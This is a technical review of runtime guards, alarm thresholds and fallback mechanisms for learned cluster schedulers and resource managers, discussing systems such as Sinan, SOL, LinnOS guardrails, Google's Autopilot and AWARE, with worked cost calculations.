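An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. Let $L$ be the harm that a correct intervention avoids and $g$ the gain that a false alarm gives up. Intervening avoids $L$ with probability $p$ and gives up $g$ with probability $1-p$, so it pays on average if

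$$pL > (1-p)\,g, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{g}{g+L}$$

In the example, $(1-p)/p$ is 9,999/95, so $L$ must be more than about 105 times $g$. If a false alarm delays one request by 10 milliseconds and a correct alarm saves one request from a one-second delay, the ratio is 100 and the guard does slightly more harm than good. If a correct alarm prevents a one-minute outage for thousands of users, the guard is easily worth its false alarms. Elkan illustrates the same reasoning with a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

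$L$ is the harm that the intervention avoids, which may be less than the harm of the failure. If the fallback scheduler would have caused the same outage half the time, $L$ is half the harm of the outage. Elkan also warns against measuring harms and benefits from different baselines. An operator who counts lost performance as a harm of false alarms should not count the same performance again as a benefit of leaving the policy alone.

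The ratio of 105 only shows whether this guard is better than no guard, and a different threshold might be better still. The table adds two invented thresholds and assumes that $L = 200g$.

| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Daily benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 1,000 | $15{,}000g$ |
| Medium | 95 | 9,999 | $9{,}001g$ |
| Loose | 97 | 29,997 | $-10{,}597g$ |

Moving from the strict threshold to the medium one catches 15 more failures and adds about 9,000 false alarms, which pays only if $L$ exceeds $600g$. Lowering a threshold is worthwhile as long as the extra hits outweigh the extra false alarms:

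$$\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta f} > \frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{g}{L}$$

Interventions can have other costs. Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues (2019), in *Fire Now, Fire Later*, studied alarms in office work, such as a warning that an unemployed person may be receiving too much benefit. Their model adds a cost $c$ for every intervention, right or wrong, and an effectiveness $e$, the share of the harm that an intervention still prevents at that point. The break-even rule becomes

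$$p > \frac{c+g}{eL+g}$$

In a cluster, $c$ might be the cost of starting replicas at each handover, and $e$ falls as a queue grows. If a late alarm prevents only half the harm, the required ratio of $L$ to $g$ in the example doubles to about 210, even with $c = 0$.

Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues used past records of loan applications, traffic fines and unemployment benefits to find the lowest-cost threshold as the costs of intervening and of a bad outcome varied. It was best never to intervene when an intervention cost about as much as the bad outcome, and to intervene every time when the bad outcome cost far more. A tuned threshold helped between these extremes. Likewise, if a scheduler's failures are harmful enough and the learned policy's advantage over the fallback is small enough, the operator should always run the fallback.

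### Waiting for several alarms in a row

A monitor can reduce false alarms by intervening only after several consecutive readings above the threshold, as the video-streaming guard did. For example, a monitor that takes a reading every second and has a 1% false-alarm rate produces 864 false readings a day. If errors are independent, three in a row occur once in a million readings, or about once every 12 days.

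Waiting for three alarm readings in a row delays the response by at least two seconds. In the earlier example of a service that falls behind by 50 requests a second, the queue grows by another 100 in that time. The delay may be longer, because a reading that doesn't signal an alarm restarts the count. If each reading during an overload has an independent 95% chance of signaling an alarm, the first three all do so only 86% of the time. The method can't help with a single bad placement that can't be undone by the time of the second reading.

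In practice, errors tend to come in runs, because whatever caused one false reading is usually still present a second later. Suppose the monitor is still wrong 1% of the time, but each false reading has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The false readings then form about 173 runs a day, and 64% of these last for at least three readings. Waiting for three in a row therefore reduces false interventions only from 173 to 111 a day, whereas it would reduce them to one every 12 days if errors were independent.

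*Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) reports that engineers of attack detectors for control systems usually calculate the false-alarm rate by assuming that errors are independent, and that the result is consistently wrong. The remedy is to simulate the system for a long time at each of many thresholds, record the false-alarm rates in a table, and look up the threshold that gives the desired rate.

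A 14-second alarm delay in an intensive-care unit halved the number of false alarms, and a 19-second delay cut alarms by 67%, according to *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023). If successive readings had been independent, delays this long would presumably have removed nearly all the false alarms.

A fixed waiting time also works poorly when failures differ in severity. *Alerting on SLOs*, Google's guidance for engineers who run online services, describes an alert that waits an hour before reporting either a total outage or a 0.2% error rate. By then, a total outage has used up 140% of the errors that the SLO allows in 30 days. A momentary recovery also restarts the clock, so a service that fluctuates around its target may never trigger the alert. Google recommends against this method. A guard for a scheduler could wait for several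 readings when scores are moderately high and intervene at once when they are extreme.

The results for office work are more favourable to waiting, perhaps because bad outcomes there develop over weeks. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues let a program choose how many readings above the threshold, from one to seven, to require before intervening. This almost never cost more than intervening at the first reading, and it sometimes cut costs by 20% or more. In most cases it made no difference because the program chose not to wait.

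### Three guards for Sinan

*When Machine Learning Isn’t Sure* (Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on alarm thresholds in cluster management. The researchers tested guards on Sinan, which manages services made of many small programs. Sinan is a supervised predictor trained on labelled examples, not a reinforcement-learning policy. Once a second, it uses its forecasts of response times and QoS violations to choose among several ways to divide processor time among the programs.

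The researchers ran a social-network application on seven machines and added 50 users every two minutes. Sinan had almost no violations up to 150 users, the most its training data covered, but violations rose to 5% at 200 users and to over 22% at 450. With more users, each timeline read returned more posts and took longer, so the relation Sinan had learned between resources and response time no longer held.

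Each of the three guards estimated the uncertainty of every prediction and used a fallback when the uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The fallback was an autoscaling rule that Amazon recommends. It adds 10% more resources when processor use reaches 60%, adds 30% more when use reaches 70%, and removes resources when use falls below 40%. The rule runs at the same time as Sinan's predictor, so its output is ready if the guard switches to it.

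| Guard | Condition for using the fallback | QoS violations compared with Sinan alone | Resources the estimate needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Input farther from the training average than 90% of training inputs | Fewer | A few bytes |
| Conformal | Prediction interval wider than 15% of the forecast | 2% to 11% fewer | Kilobytes of memory, milliseconds |
| Bayesian | Standard deviation above 15% of the forecast | 4% to 16% fewer | 760 MB of memory, 98% processor use |

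These reductions are presumably in percentage points, since Gohil and colleagues call the conformal guard's reduction substantial. All three guards allocated about as much processor time to the application as Sinan alone did, though their conference slides describe the conformal and Bayesian allocations as lower. A more cautious autoscaling rule had the fewest violations but allocated up to three times as much processor time. The ranking of the guards was similar when the load followed a daily cycle and when it changed at random.

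The Bayesian guard's lead could come from better predictions or better uncertainty estimates, because replacing Sinan's neural network with a Bayesian one changed both. Gohil and colleagues recommend the conformal guard instead, because they had assumed that the operator could not replace Sinan's model. They plot the violations of the autoscaling rule on its own but give no figures for it in the text. That comparison matters because, beyond 150 users, a guard could improve on Sinan simply by using the fallback nearly all the time.

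Gohil and colleagues also varied the threshold of the conformal and Bayesian guards from 5% to 25% in five-point steps. As the threshold rose, the guards used the fallback less often and violations outside the training range increased. They describe this trend in the text but give the values only in charts. The sweep therefore doesn't establish a best threshold, which would also depend on how much performance is lost to unnecessary fallbacks at familiar loads.

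These percentages can be converted to milliseconds because the uncertainty is in the same unit as the forecast. According to the slides, 15% corresponds to an interval about 10 milliseconds wide. The paper gives about 5 milliseconds, which agrees if that figure is 5 milliseconds either way. At the same response time, a threshold of 5% would allow an interval of about 3 milliseconds, and one of 25% about 17 milliseconds. An operator who knows how close the service is to its SLO can use these widths to choose a threshold.

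A distance has no such meaning, so the researchers set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the training distances, which flags 10% of the training inputs. If ordinary traffic resembles the training data, a guard that acts once a second would use the fallback about 8,640 times a day even when nothing is wrong. This is tolerable for Sinan because each fallback lasts only a second, but it would hurt the performance of a scheduler whose placements last for hours.

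Better estimates reduce false alarms without a change of threshold. *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction* (2026) describes a method that groups similar inputs and sets each group's error margin from its past errors, instead of using one margin for all inputs. In forecasts of processor speed for 34 combinations of benchmark program and hardware, the bounds contained the true value 94% of the time and were 17% tighter than those from a single margin.

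A false alarm also does less harm when switching to the fallback loses little performance. In *The Case for Uncertainty-Governed Predictor Hierarchies in ML for Systems*, Zarkos, Stojkovic and colleagues arranged three schedulers for the same task in a sequence. A small, human-readable decision tree predicts first. If it is uncertain, a Bayesian network takes over, and if that is uncertain too, an autoscaling rule decides. A false alarm about the tree adds 31 milliseconds for the network's prediction but loses no accuracy, so $g$ is small and a low threshold makes sense.

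The tree handled 87% to 96% of decisions, and the average prediction took at most 4.27 milliseconds. Violations stayed within 0.5% of those with the Bayesian network, and the system allocated at most 5% more processor time. The tree with only the autoscaling rule as a fallback did worse on both measures, even though it reproduced 94% of the network's predictions on the training data.

### Which estimator suits which time budget

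Gohil and colleagues' other two cases have very different time limits. One is a storage system with two solid-state drives. A small neural network called Heimdall predicts whether each read or write request will be slow on its usual drive and, if so, sends it to the other. Requests typically take about 100 microseconds, so the decision can take only a few microseconds. When the guard classifies a prediction as uncertain, it sends the request to both drives and cancels the slower copy.

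A Bayesian network took 238 microseconds per prediction, longer than the request itself. The conformal method compares each request with its calibration samples, which took around 500 microseconds with about 1,000 samples. With about 100 samples it was faster, but small calibration sets produce wide intervals, and it flagged 99.84% of requests as uncertain. A guard that flags nearly every request adds its own delay and still runs the fallback almost every time. Measuring distance from the training average took only 7 microseconds.

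The researchers tested two distances on traffic recorded at Alibaba, Microsoft and Tencent. Heimdall's designers had made this traffic more intense to cause delays. The threshold was again the 90th percentile of the training distances.

| Distance | Requests flagged | Reduction in average delay | Reduction in delay at the 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 5.22% | 12% | 56% |
| Mahalanobis | 17.25% | 18% | 57% |

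The same percentile rule thus gave very different intervention rates in service, and neither was 10%. Gohil and colleagues prefer the Euclidean distance. The Mahalanobis distance duplicates another 12% of requests and barely improves the slowest ones. An operator with idle drives might still accept the extra duplicates for the lower average.

The third case is server design for Google, where a prediction replaces a simulation that takes hours. It extends the earlier work in which models failed to predict memory use on an unfamiliar server type. The new predictor is a Bayesian network. The program runs it repeatedly until the spread of its answers settles, which takes less than a minute. Its average error on familiar servers was 8.7%, slightly higher than the six ordinary models', but it also gives its uncertainty in gigabytes per second.

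The researchers trained one version on two server types, Quartz and Topaz, and tested it on those and on three others:

| Server type | In the training data? | Average error | Average uncertainty (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz and Topaz | Yes | 8.0% | 1.0 |
| Jade | No | 12.8% | 1.9 |
| Opal | No | 11.8% | 3.4 |
| Amber | No | 56.0% | 15.0 |

Judging by these averages, a threshold of 5 GB/s would generally accept predictions for Jade and Opal, which are new but similar to the training servers, and reject those for Amber. Rejecting every new server type would lose the useful predictions for Jade and Opal. Uncertainty doesn't rank the errors perfectly, since Opal had higher uncertainty than Jade but lower error. When the guard rejects a prediction, a designer can drop that configuration or run the slow simulation.

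The best estimator therefore depended on the time available and on whether the operator could change the model:

| Task | Time available | Best estimator | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server design | Minutes to hours | Bayesian network | Simulation or human judgement, only after a rejection |
| Sinan | Milliseconds, with a fixed model | Conformal prediction | Autoscaling rule, computed in parallel |
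| Storage requests | Microseconds | Distance | Request sent to both drives |

A scheduler that makes decisions seconds apart, as Decima does, has time for any of the three. But conformal prediction needs a forecast that the operator can later compare with the actual outcome. Sinan provides one by predicting response times. A reinforcement-learning policy outputs only an action, so using the conformal guard with it would require a separate model that forecasts the result of each action.

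### Calibrating the threshold to a stated risk

An operator may prefer to state an acceptable risk and set the threshold from data. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) does this for a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway. Model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead and replans at every step. At each step, the paper's controller also keeps a plan for stopping safely without the camera. This is the same idea as keeping a cluster in states from which the fallback scheduler can recover.

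The guard has to detect when the camera's estimate of the aircraft's position becomes unreliable. The calibration works as follows:

1. Record many independent runs, together with the aircraft's true position. In each run where the camera's error exceeds a fixed limit, keep the detector's score at the first such moment. This gives $m$ failure scores.
2. In service, let $N(u)$ be the number of recorded failure scores higher than the current score $u$.
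3. Raise the alarm if $\dfrac{N(u)+1}{m+1} \le 1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a number that the operator chooses.

(The full procedure also breaks ties at random.) The probability of missing a failure is then bounded:

$$\Pr(\text{miss} \mid \text{failure}) \;\le\; \delta + \frac{1}{m+1} + d_{TV}$$

The last term is the total variation distance between failures in the calibration data and failures in service.

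With 99 recorded failures and $\delta = 0.04$, the guard raises the alarm when at least four of them scored lower than the current run. If the next failure comes from the same distribution, the guard misses it only if its score is among the lowest four of the 100. The chance of that is 4%, which is within the 5% bound. Using one score per run avoids the problem of correlated readings within a run, because the runs are independent of each other.

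The camera's neural network had trained on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. The researchers calibrated the guard with 100 runs in varied weather and tested it on 900 more. The share of missed failures stayed within the chosen bound at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even with the bound at 5%. With the bound at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the guard stopped would otherwise have ended in an accident, so fewer than a fifth of the stops were unnecessary.

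The bound holds however poor the detector is, but a poor detector raises more false alarms. If harmless moments scored as high as failures, the threshold in the example would flag 96% of them. The false-alarm rate on the runway was low because the detector separated bad weather from good, and calibration can't give a detector that ability.

The method also needs more than 19 failures for a 5% bound, more than 99 for a 1% bound, and more than 999 for a 0.1% bound. Otherwise, the guard raises the alarm at every score. The failures must be independent, so a hundred flagged decisions during one overload don't count as a hundred failures. If a cluster has one serious overload a month, even the 5% bound requires 20 months of records, by which time the workload and hardware may have changed. A change of $d_{TV} = 0.1$ would raise a 5% bound to 15%. Causing failures in a simulator is quicker, but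 the difference between the simulator and the cluster then adds to the bound in the same way.

Normal operation is much easier to record, and operators can use it to limit false alarms instead. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates a robot's monitor on whole successful runs. For a cluster, the operator might record the highest score on each of 99 days without a failure and set the threshold at the 95th-lowest of these scores. If the next normal day resembles the recorded ones, the chance of any false alarm that day is at most 5%. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a related method whose threshold changes during a run. Neither method limits the number of missed failures.

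An operator with both kinds of record can calculate the lowest threshold that meets the target for false alarms and the highest that meets the target for misses. If the first is no higher than the second, any threshold between them meets both targets. Otherwise, no threshold does, and the operator has to find a better detector or accept more false alarms or more misses.

Another approach limits the total risk, whether the policy or the fallback causes the harm. Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, looked for the guard that overrides a policy as rarely as possible while keeping the overall probability of harm below a limit $\varepsilon$. They proved that the best guard intervenes when

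$$r_\pi(x) - r_F(x) \ge \tau$$

where $r_\pi(x)$ and $r_F(x)$ are the risks of the policy's action and of the safest available action for input $x$. A guard that considers only the policy's risk can waste its interventions. If the policy has a 60% risk and the fallback 58%, switching achieves little. Switching from a 10% risk to none achieves five times as much.

In practice, the operator has to estimate these risks and then calibrate $\tau$ on $n$ past cases, choosing the highest threshold at which the number of harmful outcomes, plus one, is at most $\varepsilon(n+1)$. With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, this allows nine harmful outcomes. If the fallback is always safe, the expected risk in service is then at most $\varepsilon$, as long as new cases are exchangeable with the old ones. If the fallback can also fail, the risk may exceed $\varepsilon$, but under stronger assumptions, including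 that cases are independent, the excess shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\log n)/n$. If even the safest actions carry more risk than $\varepsilon$, as they might on an overloaded cluster, no threshold can meet the limit.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on medical images, on a language model that could answer with or without extended reasoning, and on artificial data. Unlike a scheduler's decisions, the decisions in these tasks don't affect later cases, so the guarantee would not carry over directly.

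Using a guard also removes some of the data needed to recalibrate it, because after an intervention nobody observes whether the policy's decision would have caused harm. In the example with a million decisions a day, the operator would observe the five failures that the guard misses, but these are a biased sample because they all scored below the threshold. Letting through a random 1% of flagged decisions would reveal about 100 outcomes a day, roughly one of them harmful. At that rate, it would take more than three months to observe 100 of the failures that the guard normally stops.

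## How guards are built into production systems

A well-chosen threshold protects a cluster only if the guard gets enough processor time to apply it, reads current measurements, and can still act when the learned component has crashed. How hard these conditions are to meet depends on where the guard runs. A cluster-wide guard can compare many machines, but it has to wait for their measurements to cross the network. A guard on the machine itself can respond in milliseconds, but it competes with customers' work for the processor. A guard inside the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the hardware, can check every disk request, but it has to be small enough not to slow them down.

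### SOL, a framework for learning on cloud servers

*SOL* (Wang, Crankshaw and colleagues, 2022) examined the 77 management programs, or agents, that ran on each server in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their duties included updating software, watching for faults and limiting power. The researchers judged that 27 of the agents could benefit from machine learning on the server itself. A central model would often respond too late, and the data are bulky. Scanning the memory of one 16 GB virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents) every 300 milliseconds produces 100 MB of measurements a minute.

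Agents run at lower priority than customers' work and under tight limits, such as 1% of processor time, so they can stall without warning. SOL therefore divides each agent into two independent loops. The model loop collects data, trains and makes predictions. The actuator loop changes the server's settings and can still put the server in a safe state if the model loop stalls.

SOL applies four checks:

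1. It tests each measurement before the model learns from it.
2. It periodically tests whether the model's predictions are good enough. If they aren't, SOL withholds them and can send the output of a simple rule instead. The model keeps training in the meantime, so it can pass the test again later.
3. Each prediction has an expiry time. If the actuator has no current prediction when its maximum wait ends, it takes a safe action.
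4. It measures the agent's effect on the server, whatever the state of the model. If the effect is unacceptable, SOL runs a function that limits the damage and halts the actuator until the problem clears.

The fourth check usually responds only after some harm has occurred, so the other three matter even when it works.

Wang and colleagues built three agents with SOL. None is a cluster scheduler, but all three manage resources that customers' jobs depend on.

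| Agent | Learning method | Prediction made every | Longest wait for a prediction | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overclocking, which speeds up processors when a job would benefit | Reinforcement learning | 1 second | 5 seconds | Return to normal speed |
| Harvesting, which lends out idle processor cores | Supervised prediction of the cores needed | 25 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds | Return all cores |
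| Memory placement, which moves little-used data to slower memory | Multi-armed bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning | 38.4 seconds | No fixed limit | Leave data in place unless the effect check fails |

The overclocking agent explores on live servers by choosing a speed at random 10% of the time. This is tolerable because the agent has only three speeds, and a bad choice wastes some power or performance for one second. A scheduler that placed week-long jobs at random would do much more damage.

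Each agent also needs a clean-up function that operators can call whether the agent is running, hanging or dead. The function stops the agent and restores the server's settings, for example by returning all borrowed cores. Killing the program alone would leave those cores on loan. The function uses no information from the agent's memory, and calling it twice has the same effect as calling it once. An engineer who has never seen the agent's code can therefore shut the agent down safely.

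A cluster scheduler's actions would be harder to undo. An operator can quickly cancel its pending commands, but long-running jobs stay where it placed them, as they do after a switch to a fallback.

### Breaking the agents on purpose

Wang and colleagues then injected faults into the agents on a single server. The table compares the results with and without the relevant check.

| Agent and fault | Without the check | With the check |
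|---|---|---|
| Overclocking: 5% of readings are impossible values | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| Overclocking: model always picks top speed for a disk-bound job | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| Overclocking: model stalls for 30 seconds as a job goes idle | 36% more power | 3% more power |
| Harvesting: model learns from misleading readings | Slowest 1% of responses up to 40% slower | Well under 10% slower |
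| Memory placement: workload keeps changing abruptly | Meets its target 66% of the time | Meets it 90% of the time, with all checks on |

The model that always picked the top speed did no harm to a busy storage service, because that service always benefits from overclocking. A trial on that service alone would not have revealed the fault, which would have wasted power only once the workload changed.

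The misleading readings in the harvesting test were all within the normal range, so a generic test for outliers would have missed them. If a virtual machine uses all four of its cores, it may need exactly four or it may need eight, and the reading is the same. A model that learns from such readings will underestimate demand, so the check discards them. Writing the check required knowing what the measurement means.

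The memory test shows the value of checking the model as well as its effects. With only the effect check, the agent recovered immediately from brief violations but took minutes to recover when the model stayed wrong for several rounds. The model check withheld the wrong model's predictions and prevented the longer violation.

These results are good evidence that each check handles the fault it was designed for. They are weaker evidence of how the checks would handle faults that nobody anticipated, or thousands of servers failing together. The harvesting agent grew only from 1,900 lines to 1,990 when the researchers rebuilt it in SOL with all the checks.

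### Guardrails for operating-system policies

Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* that SOL ties each check to a single agent and leaves developers to write most of it. A check inside one agent cannot easily cover whether every task gets a fair share of the processor, because several learned components may together determine that. Saxena and colleagues propose that developers instead state what they want in a short specification, which a compiler turns into a monitor inside the kernel.

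A specification, called a guardrail, has a property and at least one action. The property combines a rule, such as "the average delay is below 2 milliseconds", with a trigger, which is either a timer or a call to a particular function. The rule can concern the policy's inputs, its outputs or the resulting behaviour of the system. Suggested checks include the usual ones for unfamiliar data and impossible actions, as well as tests of whether a tiny change in the input changes the decision and whether the policy's gains outweigh the overhead of running it.

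The monitor can respond to a violation in four ways: log it, replace the model with a trusted rule, request retraining on newer data, or lower the priority of some tasks or kill them to free resources. Logging suits early warnings, since it doesn't correct anything. Retraining happens offline and takes time, and it needs protection from malicious programs that might trigger it repeatedly.

The worked example is LinnOS, a supervised predictor that, like Heimdall, redirects storage requests that it expects to be slow on their usual drive. A false submit is a request that LinnOS predicted would be fast but that turned out slow. The guardrail works as follows:

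1. Every second, the monitor reads the share of false submits from a small store of values in the kernel.
2. It compares this share with a limit of 5%.
3. If the share is higher, it sets a flag that turns LinnOS off, and the kernel's default policy takes over.

In the published chart, the average delay fell after the guardrail turned LinnOS off, but stayed higher without the guardrail. The experiment illustrates the mechanism, but it doesn't measure the monitor's overhead or how often the guardrail would intervene needlessly. Checking once a second takes little compute, but a drive serving 50,000 requests a second could receive up to 50,000 bad decisions between checks.

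The published rule also has no way to turn LinnOS back on. An operator could let the model keep making predictions without acting on them, as SOL does after a failed model check, and turn it back on once they are accurate again.

The guardrail still depends on the code it guards. The talk slides by Saxena and colleagues show that LinnOS has to record the share of false submits and act on the flag. If a bug stops LinnOS from updating the share, the monitor keeps reading the last good value. Storing the time of each update would expose this fault.

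Saxena and colleagues listed the compiler among the open problems. SIGOPS's *LDOS*, a later account of the wider project, still describes runtime monitors as something its learned operating system needs. A related compiler exists for security policies. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) presents a prototype that turns a policy into a kernel monitor, with a proof that the monitor matches the policy. The compiler separates events the kernel can block from events it can only observe, and rejects policies the kernel could not enforce. A scheduler's guard needs the same distinction, because it can block the start of a job but can only observe that a response was late.

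### Learned resource managers in service

In the best-documented deployments, a learned model supplies a prediction or a setting, and hand-written rules handle everything else. Schedulers fully controlled by reinforcement learning are much rarer, and *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) reports few if any deep reinforcement-learning schedulers in production.

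Google's Autopilot sets each job's memory and processor limits and its number of copies. The cluster may kill a job's tasks if the memory limit is too low, and memory sits unused if the limit is too high. Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) reported in *Autopilot* that the jobs the system managed accounted for over 48% of the resources used across Google's fleet.

Autopilot's learned version runs many simple models for each job. Each model picks the limit $L$ with the lowest cost:

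$$w_o\,o(L) + w_u\,u(L) + w_\Delta\,\mathbb{1}[L \ne L_{\text{previous}}]$$

$o(L)$ and $u(L)$ count the usage readings above and below the limit, with more weight on recent readings. The last term is a fixed penalty for changing the limit. Suppose the limit is 8 GB, 10 of the last 100 readings were above it, and none was above 10 GB. With $w_o = 5$, $w_u = 1$ and $w_\Delta = 20$, the cost is 50 + 90 = 140 for keeping 8 GB and 100 + 20 = 120 for moving to 10 GB, so the model raises the limit. With $w_\Delta = 50$, it would keep the 8 GB limit. The model then adds a safety margin, and Autopilot uses whichever model has had the lowest cost for that job, with further penalties for switching.

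Autopilot chooses among models, an idea Rzadca and colleagues borrowed from reinforcement learning, but it doesn't need to explore. Once a job's memory use is known, a program can calculate how well any other limit would have worked, except in rare cases where the actual limit was so low that the cluster killed a task. Each model is also simple enough for engineers to explain its decisions to the job's owner.

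In a sample of 20,000 jobs, those using the learned version of Autopilot left 23% of their requested memory unused on average, compared with 46% to 60% for jobs whose owners set the limits. Serious memory failures were roughly a tenth as common. The jobs were not assigned at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But among 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month, the unused share fell from 75% to 20%, and the number of job-days with a memory failure fell from 348 to 48.

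Another Google project also combines predictions with rules. In *Take it to the Limit*, Bashir, Deng and colleagues (2021) predicted each machine's peak use so that the cluster could allocate more processor time than the machine has, because they expected that its tasks would not all peak together. They tested the method on a recorded trace and then deployed it on machines serving Google's internal production work, where it raised usable processor capacity by 10% to 16%.

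*LAVA* (2024) describes a placement method in Borg's scheduler that uses predicted lifetimes of virtual machines. A server is empty only when its last virtual machine ends, so one wrong prediction can keep it occupied for days. When filling gaps on a server, LAVA therefore gives preference to virtual machines with predicted lifetimes of at most a tenth of the server's lifetime class. On a 100-hour server, a virtual machine predicted to last 10 hours can run for 30 and usually still end before the others. This tolerance for error is part of the placement rule, so it needs no alarm.

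*AWARE* (Qiu, Mao and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to full control by reinforcement learning. Its policy sets both the number of replicas and their resource limits on Kubernetes. The paper is about production clouds, but its evaluation used 1,000 synthetic applications on an 11-server cluster, with load patterns from Azure traces.

Qiu and colleagues first trained a policy without protection. In the first 100 rounds, it violated service-level objectives about 56 times as often as the Kubernetes heuristics, which had five violations in that period. Their system, AWARE, therefore lets the heuristics run the service at first, while the policy trains on the recorded results. While the policy was still learning, this reduced violations by a factor of 16.9.

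The policy takes over from the heuristics when the average reward passes a threshold. Qiu and colleagues set it at 130, about what the heuristics achieve. With a higher threshold, the measured reward never reached it, so the heuristics stayed in control indefinitely. This suggests that the test measured the heuristics' reward rather than the policy's, in which case passing it is weak evidence that the policy is ready.

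Once the policy is in service, AWARE monitors the average and variability of the policy's rewards. If either becomes unacceptable, AWARE retrains the policy, by default on the live service. An operator can instead let the heuristics take over during retraining, which is safer for an important service. When the researchers changed the workloads, retraining reduced violations by a factor of 3.1 compared with not retraining. A trigger that was too sensitive kept the policy retraining constantly.

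Researchers are also applying reinforcement learning to virtual machine scheduling. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Virtual Machine Scheduling* (2025) is about placement. A 2025 paper by Ding and colleagues, cited in *iScheduler* (2026), applies deep reinforcement learning to rescheduling, which means moving virtual machines that are already running. A guard for rescheduling should check each move before it starts, because reversing it takes a second move.

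The evidence for these systems differs as much as the systems do:

| System | What learning contributes | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Choice among simple models | Google's fleet, in service |
| Peak prediction | Forecast for a rule on overcommitment | Recorded trace, then Google machines in service |
| AWARE | Replica counts and resource limits | Test cluster with synthetic applications |
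| SOL's overclocking agent | Processor speed | One server with injected faults |

### Trial runs, gradual rollout and rollback

Rzadca and colleagues describe how a new version of Autopilot's decision method reaches the fleet:

1. Engineers simulate it on recorded resource use from a representative sample of jobs.
2. It runs in the production service without effect. Autopilot logs its recommendations but doesn't act on them.
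3. It sets real limits for a small fraction of users in one cluster.
4. It spreads to the fleet one cluster at a time, with gaps of several hours. Engineers can reverse the change if they detect anomalies.

During the first two stages, the engineers look closely at the jobs with the worst results, and have found both programming errors and side effects this way. In the third stage, even a complete failure is unlikely to be catastrophic, because traffic can move to other clusters as long as they have room.

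Running without effect works well for Autopilot because its engineers can calculate most of what a different limit would have done. It would reveal less about a scheduler that places jobs. If the learned scheduler would have put a job on machine A and the heuristic put it on B, every later queue reflects the heuristic's choice. The log can show impossible actions and strange preferences, but only the third stage can show a long queue that the learned scheduler would build up after an hour.

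Job owners can set their own upper and lower bounds on Autopilot's limits or supply their own method for calculating the limits. Three months after Google introduced custom methods, they managed 13% of the fleet's resources. A dashboard shows what Autopilot would do even for jobs that don't use it. In one incident, a job with manual limits began to run out of memory at about 17:30, but an engineer didn't raise the limit until 19:30. The dashboard showed that Autopilot would have raised it automatically.

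Automation can also obscure the cause of a failure. One team blamed Autopilot for its memory failures and took several weeks to find the real cause, a bug in its own program. A log of every proposal, every intervention and the resulting action makes such disputes easier to settle. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) describes tests that kept this kind of log while language models controlled a load balancer. Fixed limits changed 1.63% of the decisions. In 62 decisions, a model tried to take two or three servers out of use at once, and a limit of one per cycle prevented it.

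The best models in those tests never triggered a limit, but neither did a very small model that did almost nothing. So a low intervention rate during a trial is not enough to show that a policy is good.

Testing a guard only in calm conditions can also make it look like a waste of money. *HELIOS* (2026) simulates placement policies that a language model wrote for services spread over several clouds. Guards limit how many services can move and how soon each can move again. Removing the guards under normal conditions cut the bill by 70%, because important services moved to discounted machines that the cloud provider can take back at any time. Violations didn't noticeably increase. When providers took machines back ten times as often, the unguarded services were down 97% to 98% of the time. With the guards on, violations stayed below 0.2%, although the cost doubled.

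Rolling back may involve more than restoring the old software. Autopilot's tighter limits on the 500 jobs freed memory equivalent to 1,708 machines. If other jobs have since moved into that memory, restoring the old limits means evicting them. Rzadca and colleagues note that raising a job's limits can force out lower-priority tasks, which may then displace others elsewhere. An operator who wants to be able to roll back quickly would have to keep some of the freed memory empty for a while and give up part of that gain.

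### When the guard itself fails

A guard can fail because its measurements are out of date. SOL compares each prediction's expiry time with the server's clock, so an expired prediction can look current if the clock jumps backwards. If the guard and the policy read from the same monitoring system, a single delay can leave both with old data. A guard should treat a missing or old measurement as a reason to act and, where possible, measure the quantity that matters directly, as SOL's effect checks do.

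A guard can also fail when the program it protects crashes. SOL's two loops can keep running when the model stalls, but they share a process, so a crash can end both. The processors would presumably keep their last settings until something outside the process called the clean-up function. Operators therefore need a separate program that detects when the agent has stopped responding.

The fallback may never have run under real conditions. The 2025 review *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* found that papers describe fallbacks and human intervention more often than they give evidence of complete and timely recovery. One of the reviewed studies, by Kotary and colleagues, had a simple procedure to take over if the network proposed an inconsistent order of jobs, but it was never needed in the tests. In a study by Liu and colleagues, the fallback, an exact solver, did run when part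 of a learned proposal failed a check.

A good policy makes this problem worse, because its fallback seldom runs. The learned scheduler in *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* rarely needs its reference schedule, so a fault in that schedule could go unnoticed in production for a long time. The obvious remedy is to switch to the fallback from time to time, one cluster at a time, including at busy hours. This reduces performance somewhat, but it also shows how much the learned scheduler still improves on the fallback.

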